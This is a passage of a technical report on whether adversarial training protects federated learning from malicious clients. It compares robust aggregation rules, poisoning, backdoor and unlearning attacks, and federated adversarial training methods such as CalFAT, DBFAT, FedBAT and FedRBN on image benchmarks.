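# Adversarial training as a defence against poisoning in federated learning

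## Background: federated learning, poisoning and adversarial training

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. These owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the resulting update to a server, which combines the updates. Because the server never sees the records, a dishonest client can poison the model by corrupting its own data or updates so that the trained model misbehaves. Adversarial training was built to protect models from manipulated inputs after training. It trains a model on inputs altered to make it err, paired with the correct labels, so that similar alterations fail once the model is in use. This report examines whether adversarial training also protects a federated model from poisoning by its clients.

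In *FAT*, the earliest known work to combine federated learning with adversarial training, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) tried to make federated models resist manipulation at test time. They left open whether such models could also resist malicious clients, because a server that discards suspicious updates may also discard those the model needs to become robust.

### One round, and how the server combines updates

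The standard procedure comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, a Google paper that also introduced the term "federated learning". At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model parameters, $w_t$. Each chosen client divides its data into small batches. For each batch it computes the gradient of the loss (the loss is a number that grows with the model's errors) and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it. After one or more passes over its data, client $k$ returns its new parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes a weighted average, the aggregation rule known as FedAvg:

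$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$ and $n$ is the total over the clients in the average. A client with 600 of 1,000 examples gets a weight of 0.6. Because a client can gain weight by overstating $n_k$, some researchers give every client the same weight. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on federated learning, reports that the literature uses the name FedAvg for both versions, so two papers that report results "against FedAvg" may have tested different rules.

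Neither version is secure against an attacker. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single malicious participant who knows the other updates can force any weighted average to any value. Suppose two honest clients both send 1 for some parameter and the attacker wants the equal-weight average to be −5. The attacker sends −17, since (1 + 1 − 17)/3 = −5. In this literature, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may behave in any way, including colluding with others.

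Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outlying updates. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two such rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, both of which treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the values from each end of the range and averages the rest.

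Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which scores whole updates. With $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious, the server scores each update by summing its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and it keeps only the update with the lowest score. Using only near neighbours prevents an attack in which colluding clients send extreme values to drag the centre of all the updates away from the honest ones, and an accomplice submits exactly that centre to get the lowest score. MultiKrum, a variant that averages several low-scoring updates, has long been popular because it performs better in practice, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

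For example, if five clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and −10 for a one-parameter model, the plain average is −1.14, which has the wrong sign. The median is 1.0, the trimmed mean with one value dropped at each end is about 0.97, and Krum with $f=1$ selects 1.0.

Distance between updates is a poor test in real models, which have millions of parameters, because an update can be close to the others overall while one of its parameters is far off. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, designed an attack that exploits this weakness and introduced Bulyan to reduce it. The server first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to collect a set of updates, then, for each parameter, averages the values in that set nearest to their median. According to *FedGraM* (2025), a later paper on defences, the set holds $n-2f$ updates and the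 average covers $n-4f$ values. Bulyan tolerates fewer malicious clients than simpler rules do. In a system of 51 clients, Krum and the trimmed mean are designed to cope with up to 24 malicious ones, but Bulyan with only 12. At that limit, the final average for each parameter uses just three of the 51 values.

These rules have theoretical guarantees, but the guarantees are limited. Yin and colleagues showed that, if a fraction $\alpha$ of $m$ clients is malicious and each client holds $n$ examples, the trimmed mean keeps the error to the order of $\alpha/\sqrt{n} + 1/\sqrt{nm}$. No method can achieve a better order for strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, but neural networks do not have such losses. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) also points out that a bound of this form ignores constant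 factors, which can determine whether a model is usable.

### Four attacks

The attacks that matter here differ in when they act and in what the attacker has to control.

| Attack | When it acts | What the attacker controls | Error the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | At test time | The input, within a small limit | A wrong answer on that input |
| Untargeted poisoning | During training | Data or updates of some clients | Wrong answers on test inputs generally |
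| Backdoor | During training, then again at test time | Data or updates of some clients, and later an input carrying the trigger | The attacker's chosen class whenever the trigger is present |
| Malicious unlearning request | After training, when the server deletes data | Some of a client's own data and the deletion request | A wrong answer on chosen target samples |

An evasion attacker searches for a change to one input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a trained classifier produce a wrong label. The attacker does not alter the model.

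Poisoning attacks target the model. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark, classifies them by where the attacker interferes. A data-poisoning client trains as instructed but on corrupted examples. In label flipping, for instance, it swaps the labels and leaves the images unchanged. A model-poisoning client tampers with the training process or the update itself, for example by reversing the update's sign. Hybrid attacks do both.

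Control over the update helps an attacker much more when the goal is simply to make the model fail. In the attack by Fang and colleagues, compromised clients send parameters calculated to push the global model as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise have taken, and the deviations accumulate over the rounds. Against Krum, on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, this attack raised a neural network's error rate from 0.11 to 0.75. Poisoning only the data on the compromised clients had limited success against the robust aggregation rules.

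To plant a backdoor, an attacker usually stamps a pattern (the trigger) on some training images and relabels them as the attacker's chosen class. The remaining images teach the model its normal task, so that the backdoor goes unnoticed. A federated attacker can also multiply its update by a large factor so that it survives the averaging. Experiments by Dao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, show that which aggregation rule helps depends on how conspicuous the attack is. When the attackers acted in a single round and scaled up their updates, the trimmed mean held backdoor success to 0.8%, but Krum let through 75.8%, because the scaled updates lay close to one another and so scored well. When the attackers spread unscaled poisoning over many rounds, Krum held the success of a fixed trigger to 5.1%, while the trimmed mean allowed 82.6%. These results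 therefore do not identify a safe choice for a server that does not know which attack to expect.

Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people have their data erased. This encourages federated unlearning, which removes the influence of that data from a trained model without retraining from scratch, but malicious clients can exploit the process. *FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) showed that a client can craft a deletion request that, when the server carries it out, makes the model misclassify a particular person's record held by another client. The attacker must know the target record and be able to alter a small share of its own data, but it needs no access to the model's parameters or to other clients' models, and it may have trained honestly until then. The attack barely changes overall test accuracy, which on MNIST averaged 97.2% before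 the attack and 97.0% after it.

### What adversarial training optimises

Adversarial training took its now standard form from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the loss $L$ small on average over inputs $x$ with labels $y$. Their version lets an adversary alter each input first:

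$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the defence, which adjusts the parameters to make this worst-case loss small. The set $S$ of allowed changes usually contains every change that moves no single feature (a pixel, say) by more than a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. If the loss is small across all of $S$, no attack inside $S$ succeeds, but the objective provides no guarantee against changes outside $S$.

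For a neural network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting at or near the original input, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient here is with respect to the input, and its sign gives the direction in which changing each feature raises the loss. The attacker moves every feature by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then keeps each feature within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. After several such steps, the training algorithm uses the altered input, with the correct label, for an ordinary parameter update. The fast gradient sign method requires less computation because it takes only one step, of size $\varepsilon$.

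Suppose a linear classifier has weights $w = (1, -1)$ and receives an input $x = (0.6, 0.2)$ whose correct label is +1. It computes $w \cdot x = 0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$ and predicts +1 because the result is positive. The margin is this result multiplied by the label, and a negative margin means a wrong prediction. If each feature can change by up to $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the worst input is $(0.3, 0.5)$, because the loss rises when the first feature falls and the second grows. The margin is then −0.2, so the prediction flips. PGD with steps of 0.1 reaches this input in three steps, with margins of 0.2, 0 and −0.2, and the projection cancels any further move. In general, the worst case lowers a linear classifier's margin by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

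Adversarial training would train on $(0.3, 0.5)$ with the label +1. With the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, and a learning rate of 1, a single step changes the weights to about $(1.16, -0.73)$. The margin on the original input rises to 0.55, and the worst-case margin rises from −0.2 to about −0.01. A second step makes the worst-case margin positive, so no change within the budget can then change the model's prediction for this input.

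Neural networks are harder to protect. The best models of Mądry and colleagues classified more than 89% of MNIST digits correctly under the strongest attacks in their tests, but only 46% of CIFAR-10 images. The claim that PGD comes close to the true worst case is also a conjecture, based on runs from many random starting points that ended at similar loss values. In a federated system, each client makes the perturbed inputs from its own data and the server aggregates the updates as usual.

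### Three meanings of "attack success"

Most of the evidence on whether adversarial training helps against poisoning consists of attack success rates (ASRs), but the term has at least three different meanings.

In evasion tests, the error under attack is the share of perturbed inputs the model gets wrong, or 100% minus the robust accuracy. It includes mistakes the model would have made without the perturbation. If a model gets 80% of clean inputs right and 50% of perturbed ones, its error under attack is 50%, but the perturbation accounts for only 30 percentage points of that.

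For backdoors, ASR is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Any other wrong answer counts as a failure for the attacker. A model that poisoning has reduced to guessing among ten equally common classes therefore scores about 90% on the evasion count but 10% on the backdoor count. ASR also changes from round to round. Dao and colleagues report its average over the last 30 rounds of the attack, its highest value in any round, and the number of rounds it stays above 50% after the attack ends. With a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, the averages were similar, at 58.2% under FedAvg and 59.5% under the median. But the peak was 70.5% under FedAvg and 90.9% under the median, and after the attack ended, ASR stayed above 50% for 263 rounds under FedAvg and only six under the median.

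Chen and colleagues use attack success rate (ASR) to mean the share of target samples that the target client's model misclassifies after unlearning. They drew 40 targets at random. They separately report the share that would be misclassified even after an honest deletion, which ranged from 0 to 15%. For untargeted poisoning, researchers usually report the model's test error instead of an ASR.

A defence can lower one of these rates while leaving another unchanged or even raising it. Suppose the linear classifier has a third feature that is 0 in every ordinary input and 1 when the trigger is present, and that adversarial training by honest clients and poisoning by dishonest ones together produce the weights $(2, 0, -1.5)$. On the input $(0.6, 0.2, 0)$ the margin is 1.2. The worst change of 0.3 per feature reduces it by 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05, which leaves 0.15, so evasion fails. The trigger reduces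 the margin by 1.5, which flips the answer. With the original weights $(1, -1, 0)$, a small perturbation flips the answer but the trigger has no effect. An evaluation that measured only evasion would therefore rate the poisoned model as an improvement on the original.

The trigger succeeds because it moves a feature by 1 when the budget is 0.3. If it had moved the feature by only 0.3, the margin would have stayed positive. Some real triggers resemble evasion perturbations. Dao and colleagues tested attacks that optimise the trigger against the current global model, and found success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any client had begun to poison. Such a trigger exploits features the model has already learned from clean data. Adversarial training would probably weaken that part of the attack, though not necessarily the part that poisoning adds later.

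The min-max objective has even less bearing on attacks made through deletion requests. Its guarantee covers changes to an input while the parameters stay fixed, but a deletion changes the parameters and leaves the target input as it was. An input with a comfortable margin before the deletion can therefore lose it. The attack would also be hard to notice from overall accuracy, because CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points if all 40 targets among them went from right to wrong. Chen and colleagues tried federated adversarial training against their own attack because the crafted requests contain deliberately altered samples, which they argued could count as adversarial data. But adversarial training prepares a model to classify altered samples, and in this attack the model is made to forget them.

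## Running adversarial training on the clients

In federated adversarial training (FAT), clients perturb their own training inputs. This multiplies the computation each client has to do but does not change what the server does. FAT is also much less effective when clients hold different kinds of data. Much of the research since 2020 addresses one of these two problems.

### One round, step by step

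A round begins when the server sends the global model to the participating clients. Small experiments usually include every client, while larger ones might select ten out of 100. Adding clients raises the total computation but not the amount each client must do, which is the main practical obstacle. *CalFAT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) therefore argues that FAT matters more for federations of a few well-equipped organisations than for large networks of small devices.

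Each client then searches for perturbations that fool its own copy of the model. It has to set a norm and a budget, which together usually limit the change to each pixel, and a number of PGD steps. Zizzo and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and used 40 steps. On CIFAR-10 they allowed 8/255, or about 0.03, with ten steps.

The amount of computation depends largely on the number of steps. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as ordinary training on the same sample. A client that perturbs $K$ of the $N$ samples in a batch, using $T$ steps, runs $N + KT$ of these pairs of passes instead of $N$. With half the batch perturbed, ten steps take about six times as much computation as ordinary training, and 40 steps take 21 times as much. *Federated Robustness Propagation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues,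 2021) puts the usual overhead at three to ten times. The paper's operation counts imply a factor of eight for clients that used seven PGD steps.

A client can avoid most of this computation by taking a single step with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). *SAFE* (2026), a federated system for brain-computer interfaces, describes this as the way to run FAT on clients with little computing power. But using a single step can weaken the defence. In a test on pooled CIFAR-10 data, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, found that a model trained on single-step examples classified 27% of perturbed images correctly, against 47% for a model trained with PGD. The test also used a single-step attack, so the model trained on single-step examples did worse even against the kind of attack it was trained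 on.

Memory can be as scarce as computing time. Robust models need to be large to stay accurate, and *FedProphet* (2024) points out that phones and other small devices may not have enough memory to train one. A device can move parts of the model to external storage and back, but each extra pass repeats the transfers, and the delays can take up most of the training time.

Once it has the perturbed samples, the client mixes them with clean ones. In the version that Zizzo and colleagues introduced, it computes the following gradient for each batch:

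$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i) \;+ \sum_{i=K+1}^{N} \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x_i,\, y_i)$$

The first sum covers the perturbed samples and the second the clean ones. A smaller share $K/N$ requires less computation but also changes what the model learns. The next section covers how to choose $K/N$.

The client uses this gradient to update its parameters, and can make one or more passes over its local data before reporting back. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) chose five passes per round in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*. With two, training progressed very slowly, which means more rounds of communication. Twenty also slowed training, possibly because the clients' models overfitted to their own data. Every pass normally repeats the attack, so five passes take five times as much computation as one.

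Finally, the client sends its parameters to the server for averaging, which takes no more resources than in ordinary federated learning. Because the server receives only parameters, it cannot directly check that a client did the compute-heavy part of the work.

### The first results, in ideal conditions

Zizzo and colleagues first tried the procedure in a setting they called idealised. They split each dataset equally among 51 clients, all of which took part in every round and perturbed half of each batch. They compared the result with adversarial training on the pooled data. Fashion-MNIST, the second dataset in the table, consists of small greyscale images of clothing.

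| Dataset | Budget and PGD steps | Robust accuracy, pooled | Robust accuracy, federated | Clean accuracy, pooled | Clean accuracy, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3, 40 steps | 92.76% | 90.92% | 99.15% | 99.09% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15, 15 steps | 80.35% | 69.41% | 89.33% | 88.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 10 steps | 38.58% | 35.59% | 75.20% | 70.29% |

Robust accuracy fell by two or three points on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when training went from pooled to federated. On Fashion-MNIST it fell by 11 points, a drop that Zizzo and colleagues called modest and did not explain. Clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST barely changed, so someone who tested only on clean images would have missed the drop.

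The set-up also favoured the method because, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, each client trained on just one batch of 64 images before the server averaged the updates, which left the local models little time to drift apart. Zizzo and colleagues then moved to a more realistic dataset of handwritten characters from 3,500 users, with three clients per round and a full pass over each client's data. There, training with half of each batch perturbed failed to converge, and it worked only after they changed the share of perturbed samples during training. Even then, clients with lower clean accuracy tended to have lower robust accuracy too, so an average over clients hid some that had little protection.

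### Why unequal data makes it harder

Clients in a real federation rarely have identically distributed data. One hospital may see mostly fractures and another mostly tumours. Researchers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). The form most studied in federated adversarial training (FAT) is label skew, where the mix of classes differs between clients but the images within each class are similar across clients.

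Suppose 90% of client A's images show cats and 10% show dogs, while client B has the reverse. Both clients' models receive a blurry image that fits a cat and a dog equally well. Client A's model should assign a 90% probability to cat, and client B's should assign 10%. The two models disagree, although each is right for its own client's data.

In the CalFAT paper, Chen and colleagues proved that if clients train with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, the variance between their parameters converges to a constant above zero as their datasets grow. More data therefore does not eliminate the differences between the clients' models, and the server averages models that fit different problems.

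Adversarial training makes this worse, because a client can perturb only the images it has. A client with no dogs contributes no perturbed dogs, and its local model gets no practice at resisting attacks on them. Models also need more passes over the data to fit perturbed images than clean ones. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that, for these reasons, adversarial training on imbalanced data gives a client a more biased decision boundary than ordinary training would. (The decision boundary separates the inputs that a model assigns to one class from those it assigns to another.)

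An experiment in the CalFAT paper shows how quickly this happens. Chen and colleagues started five clients from the same well-trained model and trained each for one local epoch with the strongest existing method they had tested. One client's model then classified 97% of the images in one class correctly but got every image wrong in six of the other nine classes.

Averaging recovers only some of what the local models lose. In the CalFAT experiments, plain FAT classified 42% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly when every client had the same mix of classes. Under strong label skew, this robust accuracy fell to 27%, and clean accuracy fell from 76% to 47%. When Chen and colleagues spread the skewed data over 100 clients instead of five, robust accuracy fell to 15%, compared with 10% for a model that always gives the same answer.

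Standard remedies for drift do little here. FedProx, for example, adds a penalty when a client moves its parameters far from the global model's. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised the robust accuracy of plain FAT on non-IID data from 26.8% to 27.5%, averaged over four attacks. More adversarial training doesn't necessarily help either. *RobQFL* (2025), a study of federated models for quantum computers, sorted the data so that each client held only a few labels. Increasing adversarial training then made the clients' gradients conflict more, and the robustness gains seen with evenly mixed data disappeared or reversed.

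### Three repairs for unequal data

CalFAT supplies each client's class mix to the loss directly, so that the parameters do not have to absorb it. The calibrated loss on a perturbed image $\tilde{x}$ with label $y$ is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma_y\big(f(\tilde{x}) + \log \pi_i\big)$$

Here $f$ gives the network's raw score for each class, and $\pi_i$ is the share of each class on client $i$, plus a small constant so that the logarithm is defined when a class is missing. The function $\sigma_y$ (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities and returns the one for the correct class. For client A in the example above, $\log \pi_i$ is about 2.2 higher for cats than for dogs, which is the difference in score that corresponds to 90% confidence. Client A's network can therefore give the blurry image equal scores for both animals. Client B's network can do the same, so the two networks now agree.

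The loss also protects classes that a client lacks. Ordinary cross-entropy lowers the score of a missing class with every sample. With calibration, the missing class starts with a probability close to zero, so training lowers its score very little. The client also uses its class shares when it searches for perturbations, choosing the one that moves the calibrated prediction furthest from the prediction on the clean image. Chen and colleagues proved that the clients' models converge to the same parameters under this scheme, provided that images within a class follow the same distribution on every client.

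CalFAT mainly improved clean accuracy. With five clients and strong label skew on CIFAR-10, it reached 64.7% clean accuracy, compared with 47.0% for plain FAT. Robust accuracy rose from 26.7% to 31.1% against 20-step PGD, but only from 22.5% to 22.9% against AutoAttack, a much stronger test that combines several attacks. The calibrated training loss contributed more than the calibrated search for perturbations. In a test with even stronger skew, removing the calibrated loss lowered robust accuracy against PGD by nine points, while removing the calibrated search lowered it by two.

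Zhang and colleagues took a different approach in their method, DBFAT (decision boundary based federated adversarial training). It keeps the ordinary cross-entropy loss (CE) but weights the samples and ties each local model to the global one:

$$\rho\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\mathrm{loc}}(x_{\mathrm{adv}}),\, y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\mathrm{loc}}(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\,\big\|\,f_{\mathrm{glo}}(x)\big)$$

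The KL divergence in the second term measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. Minimising it trains the local model to give a perturbed image probabilities close to those the global model gives the clean original. The global model has drawn on every client's data, so its decision boundary should be less biased than the local model's. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of this term.

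The weight $\rho$ depends on how close a sample lies to the decision boundary. The client counts the PGD steps $d_i$ needed to make the model misclassify sample $i$, and sets $\rho_i = 1 - d_i/\sum_j d_j$, where the sum runs over the batch. In a batch of three samples that need one, four and five steps, the weights are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, so the most vulnerable sample counts most. The formula has much less effect in larger batches. With 64 samples that need five steps on average, the weights range only from about 0.997 for a one-step sample to 0.97 for a ten-step one. Surprisingly, removing the weights still lowered average robust accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10 from 27.8% to 25.9%, while removing the global term lowered it only to 26.8%.

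DBFAT did well in a harder setting than CalFAT's main test, with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. On non-IID CIFAR-10, it reached 52.2% clean accuracy and 21.2% accuracy against AutoAttack, while plain FAT reached only 15.3% and 8.6%. But the next-best method, which trains on blends of clean and perturbed images, was close behind DBFAT at 48.2% and 19.4%.

Qiao, Adhikary and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Hybrid Training and Self-Adversarial Distillation*, combined a weighted loss with a way of sharing features between clients. Their method, FedBAT, minimises

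$$(1-\lambda)\,L(x, y) + \lambda\,L(x_{\mathrm{adv}}, y) + \big\|f^{e}(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) - \bar{X}_y\big\|^2$$

The first two terms balance clean against perturbed samples. For CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ was set to 0.875, which gives the perturbed loss seven times the weight of the clean loss. The last term is a form of distillation, which means training one model to match the outputs of another. Each client randomly crops, flips or rotates its clean images and passes them through the network's feature extractor ($f^e$). It averages the features for each class and sends these averages to the server along with its update. The server averages them across clients to get $\bar{X}_y$, a typical set of features for class $y$. In the next round, every client trains its network so that perturbed images of a class produce features close to that average. This adds negligible computation compared with training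 the network.

On Fashion-MNIST, with five clients and moderate label skew, FedBAT reached 50.3% accuracy against AutoAttack and 73.4% on clean data, compared with 45.0% and 68.0% for plain FAT. The methods were much closer on CIFAR-10, where FedBAT reached 20.7% against AutoAttack, CalFAT 20.3%, plain FAT 20.2% and DBFAT 19.8%. Qiao and colleagues trained on only a tenth of the data and gave no error bars for these figures, so the ranking could easily be noise. CalFAT's large lead in clean accuracy had also shrunk to less than a percentage point, perhaps because the skew was milder.

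In the same experiment, a federated model with no adversarial training classified 58.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 1.2% under AutoAttack. Plain FAT raised accuracy by 19 points on the perturbed images but lowered it by 15 points on the clean ones.

### Sharing robustness with clients that cannot afford it

The repairs so far require every client to have the resources for adversarial training. Hong and colleagues asked whether a few well-equipped clients could do it for the rest. Simply averaging the two groups' models gave limited robustness, and they attributed much of the problem to batch normalisation.

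A batch-normalisation layer rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance. Perturbed images produce different means and variances from clean ones, so it helps to keep separate statistics for each. A client can estimate both sets only if it trains adversarially, because clean images alone provide no data for the perturbed set.

In the method of Hong and colleagues, FedRBN, the server fills the gap. It averages the adversarial statistics of the well-equipped clients, giving most weight to those whose clean statistics most resemble the receiving client's. The receiving client freezes these borrowed statistics and trains on its clean images with the loss

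$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x;\mathrm{BN}_c),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x;\mathrm{BN}_a),\, y\big)$$

where $\mathrm{BN}_c$ and $\mathrm{BN}_a$ are the clean and adversarial statistics and $\lambda$ is normally 0.5. The second term adjusts the other parameters so that the network still works when it uses the borrowed statistics, as it does at test time. This doubles the cost of ordinary training, which is still only a quarter of the cost of seven-step adversarial training.

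Hong and colleagues tested FedRBN on 50 clients with images of digits from five sources, including handwriting and photographs of house numbers. Robust accuracy was 62.0% when every client trained adversarially and 55.8% when only 20% did, which cut total computation by about 60%. In a separate test with AutoAttack, FedRBN had 48.3% accuracy, compared with 32.9% for adversarial training with plain averaging. FedRBN also sends the server more statistics about each client's data, which Hong and colleagues acknowledge could leak private details.

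FedRBN addresses differences in how clients' images look, not in which classes each client has. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison under strong label skew, it reached 21.3% accuracy against AutoAttack, slightly below the 22.5% of plain FAT.

### Recent robust accuracies

Work from 2025 and 2026 reports much higher accuracy, but mostly against weaker attacks. Dang and colleagues gave ten clients one CIFAR-10 class each, and the global model reached only 11% clean accuracy, little better than guessing. When they gave every client some images of all ten classes from a common pool, clean accuracy rose to 67%. Their best configuration, which shared 40% of the data, reached 70.1% on clean images and 54.8% on perturbed ones. However, sharing this much data removes part of the reason for using federated learning.

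The robust accuracies in that study should also be read with caution. The main test used a single-step attack, and Dang and colleagues added random noise to the test images beforehand because noise can disrupt a carefully built perturbation. For ten clients with evenly mixed data, they report 77% accuracy under a PGD attack but only 66% on clean images. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so worst-case robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, and the 77% does not measure the worst case.

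Dang and colleagues also report beating CalFAT, but the clean accuracy they give for it, 64.69%, is the one Chen and colleagues published for a much smaller network. With a ResNet-18, the type of network they adapted, CalFAT had reached 76.7% accuracy on clean images and 47.9% against 20-step PGD without sharing any data.

The newest variant, from *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), filters images before they reach the network. It uses singular value decomposition to split each image into components ordered by strength, then applies a mask that rescales them to suppress those that attacks exploit. Each client learns the mask along with its model, training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images with the FedProx penalty. On non-IID CIFAR-10, the larger of two networks classified 54 to 57%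 of perturbed images correctly, compared with 46 to 48% for plain FAT. On non-IID house-number images, it classified only 25 to 29% correctly, about two to three points above plain FAT.

In these tests, the attacking client built perturbed images against its own local model and then used them on someone else's. Such transfer attacks are generally easier to resist than white-box attacks, in which the attacker computes gradients on the target model. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. Only figures for the same attack are comparable, and only roughly, because the networks and data splits also differ.

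| Source | Method | Clients and data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and colleagues | Plain FAT | 51, equal parts | 70.3% | 35.6% (PGD, 10 steps) |
| Chen and colleagues | CalFAT | 5, strong label skew | 64.7% | 31.1% (PGD, 20 steps); 22.9% (AutoAttack) |
| Zhang and colleagues | DBFAT | 100, ten per round, non-IID | 52.2% | 27.0% (PGD, 20 steps); 21.2% (AutoAttack) |
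| Qiao and colleagues | FedBAT | 5, moderate label skew, a tenth of the data | 46.0% | 24.7% (PGD, 40 steps); 20.7% (AutoAttack) |
| Dang and colleagues | PGD training with added noise | 10, evenly mixed | 66.2% | 51.5% (single step, noise added to test images) |
| Xiong and colleagues | Input filter with FedProx | Non-IID | 77.5% | 54.1–56.8% (transfer attacks) |

The highest scores in the table come from the weakest tests. The three methods with AutoAttack results score between 20% and 23%, so they misclassify nearly four in five perturbed images. A more thorough search by the attacker also lowers the scores. On handwritten characters, Zizzo and colleagues saw robust accuracy fall by a further 10 to 20% when they gave PGD 100 steps and 40 random starting points.

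All these figures measure resistance to evasion in models trained by honest clients. According to *Lorica* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning robust models for individual clients, most FAT methods assume that the clients are benign. Hong and colleagues distinguish robustness at test time from protection of the training process, and suggest adding robust aggregation to protect training. A high score in the table is therefore no evidence that a model would resist poisoning.

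Some of the repairs could even give a dishonest client more to exploit. FedBAT's class features are a plain average over clients, so they have the same weakness as FedAvg. FedRBN takes its adversarial statistics from the minority of clients that train adversarially, so a dishonest client in that group would influence all the others. DBFAT ties each local model to the global one, which would be a poor guide if an attacker had already poisoned it. The experiments on these three methods did not include such attacks.

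## Choosing the share of adversarial samples

Researchers most often have clients perturb half of each batch. On realistic federated data, starting with a share that large can prevent the model from converging. Zizzo and colleagues found a schedule that works better, and other researchers later adapted the share to clients with little computing power. But all of them chose the share for resistance to evasion, which may not be the right criterion for a defence against poisoning.

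### What a larger share buys and costs

When a client perturbs $K$ of the $N$ samples in a batch, dividing its gradient by $N$ shows what the ratio does:

$$g = \frac{K}{N}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)\right] + \frac{N-K}{N}\left[\frac{1}{N-K}\sum_{i=K+1}^{N}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x_i,\,y_i)\right]$$

The first bracket is the average gradient over the perturbed samples and the second is the average over the clean ones. The adversarial ratio $K/N$ sets the weight of each average. At 0.5 they count equally, and at 0.8 the perturbed average counts four times as much. If the two averages point in similar directions, the ratio makes little difference to the update. If they conflict, a higher ratio makes the model more robust but less accurate on clean samples. A higher ratio also takes more computation.

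The first few perturbed samples can bring most of the benefit. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), an early study of adversarial training on pooled data, varied the number of perturbed images in batches of 32. Including four raised accuracy on perturbed images from 31.5% to 71.7% at the smallest perturbation budget and from 29.7% to 65.8% at the largest, while clean accuracy stayed at about 78%. Going above 16 did not significantly improve robustness and lowered clean accuracy by up to one further percentage point, so most of the paper's experiments used 16. However, the models were trained and tested on a single-step attack, which is easier to resist than PGD.

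*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents a widely used software library that also uses half as its default. The library's `ratio` parameter sets the proportion of each batch that is replaced with perturbed versions, and a value of 1 leaves no clean samples.

In federated training, moving from a mixed batch to a fully perturbed one can lower clean accuracy, depending on the dataset. Qiao and colleagues compared the two on unevenly distributed data. On Fashion-MNIST, perturbing every sample raised accuracy against AutoAttack from 43.7% to 45.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 71.2% to 68.0%. On MNIST, it raised robust accuracy from 7.2% to 11.1% without lowering clean accuracy. Differences this small could be noise, so they are weak evidence for either choice.

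In the CalFAT paper, Chen and colleagues give a different reason for keeping some samples clean: it helps training converge and stay stable. Zizzo and colleagues had found that even keeping half the batch clean may not be enough for this.

### The FE-MNIST schedule

Zizzo and colleagues studied the ratio most closely on FE-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters from 3,500 users, divided into 62 classes. In each of 2,500 rounds, three clients trained on batches of ten, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 and up to 40 PGD steps.

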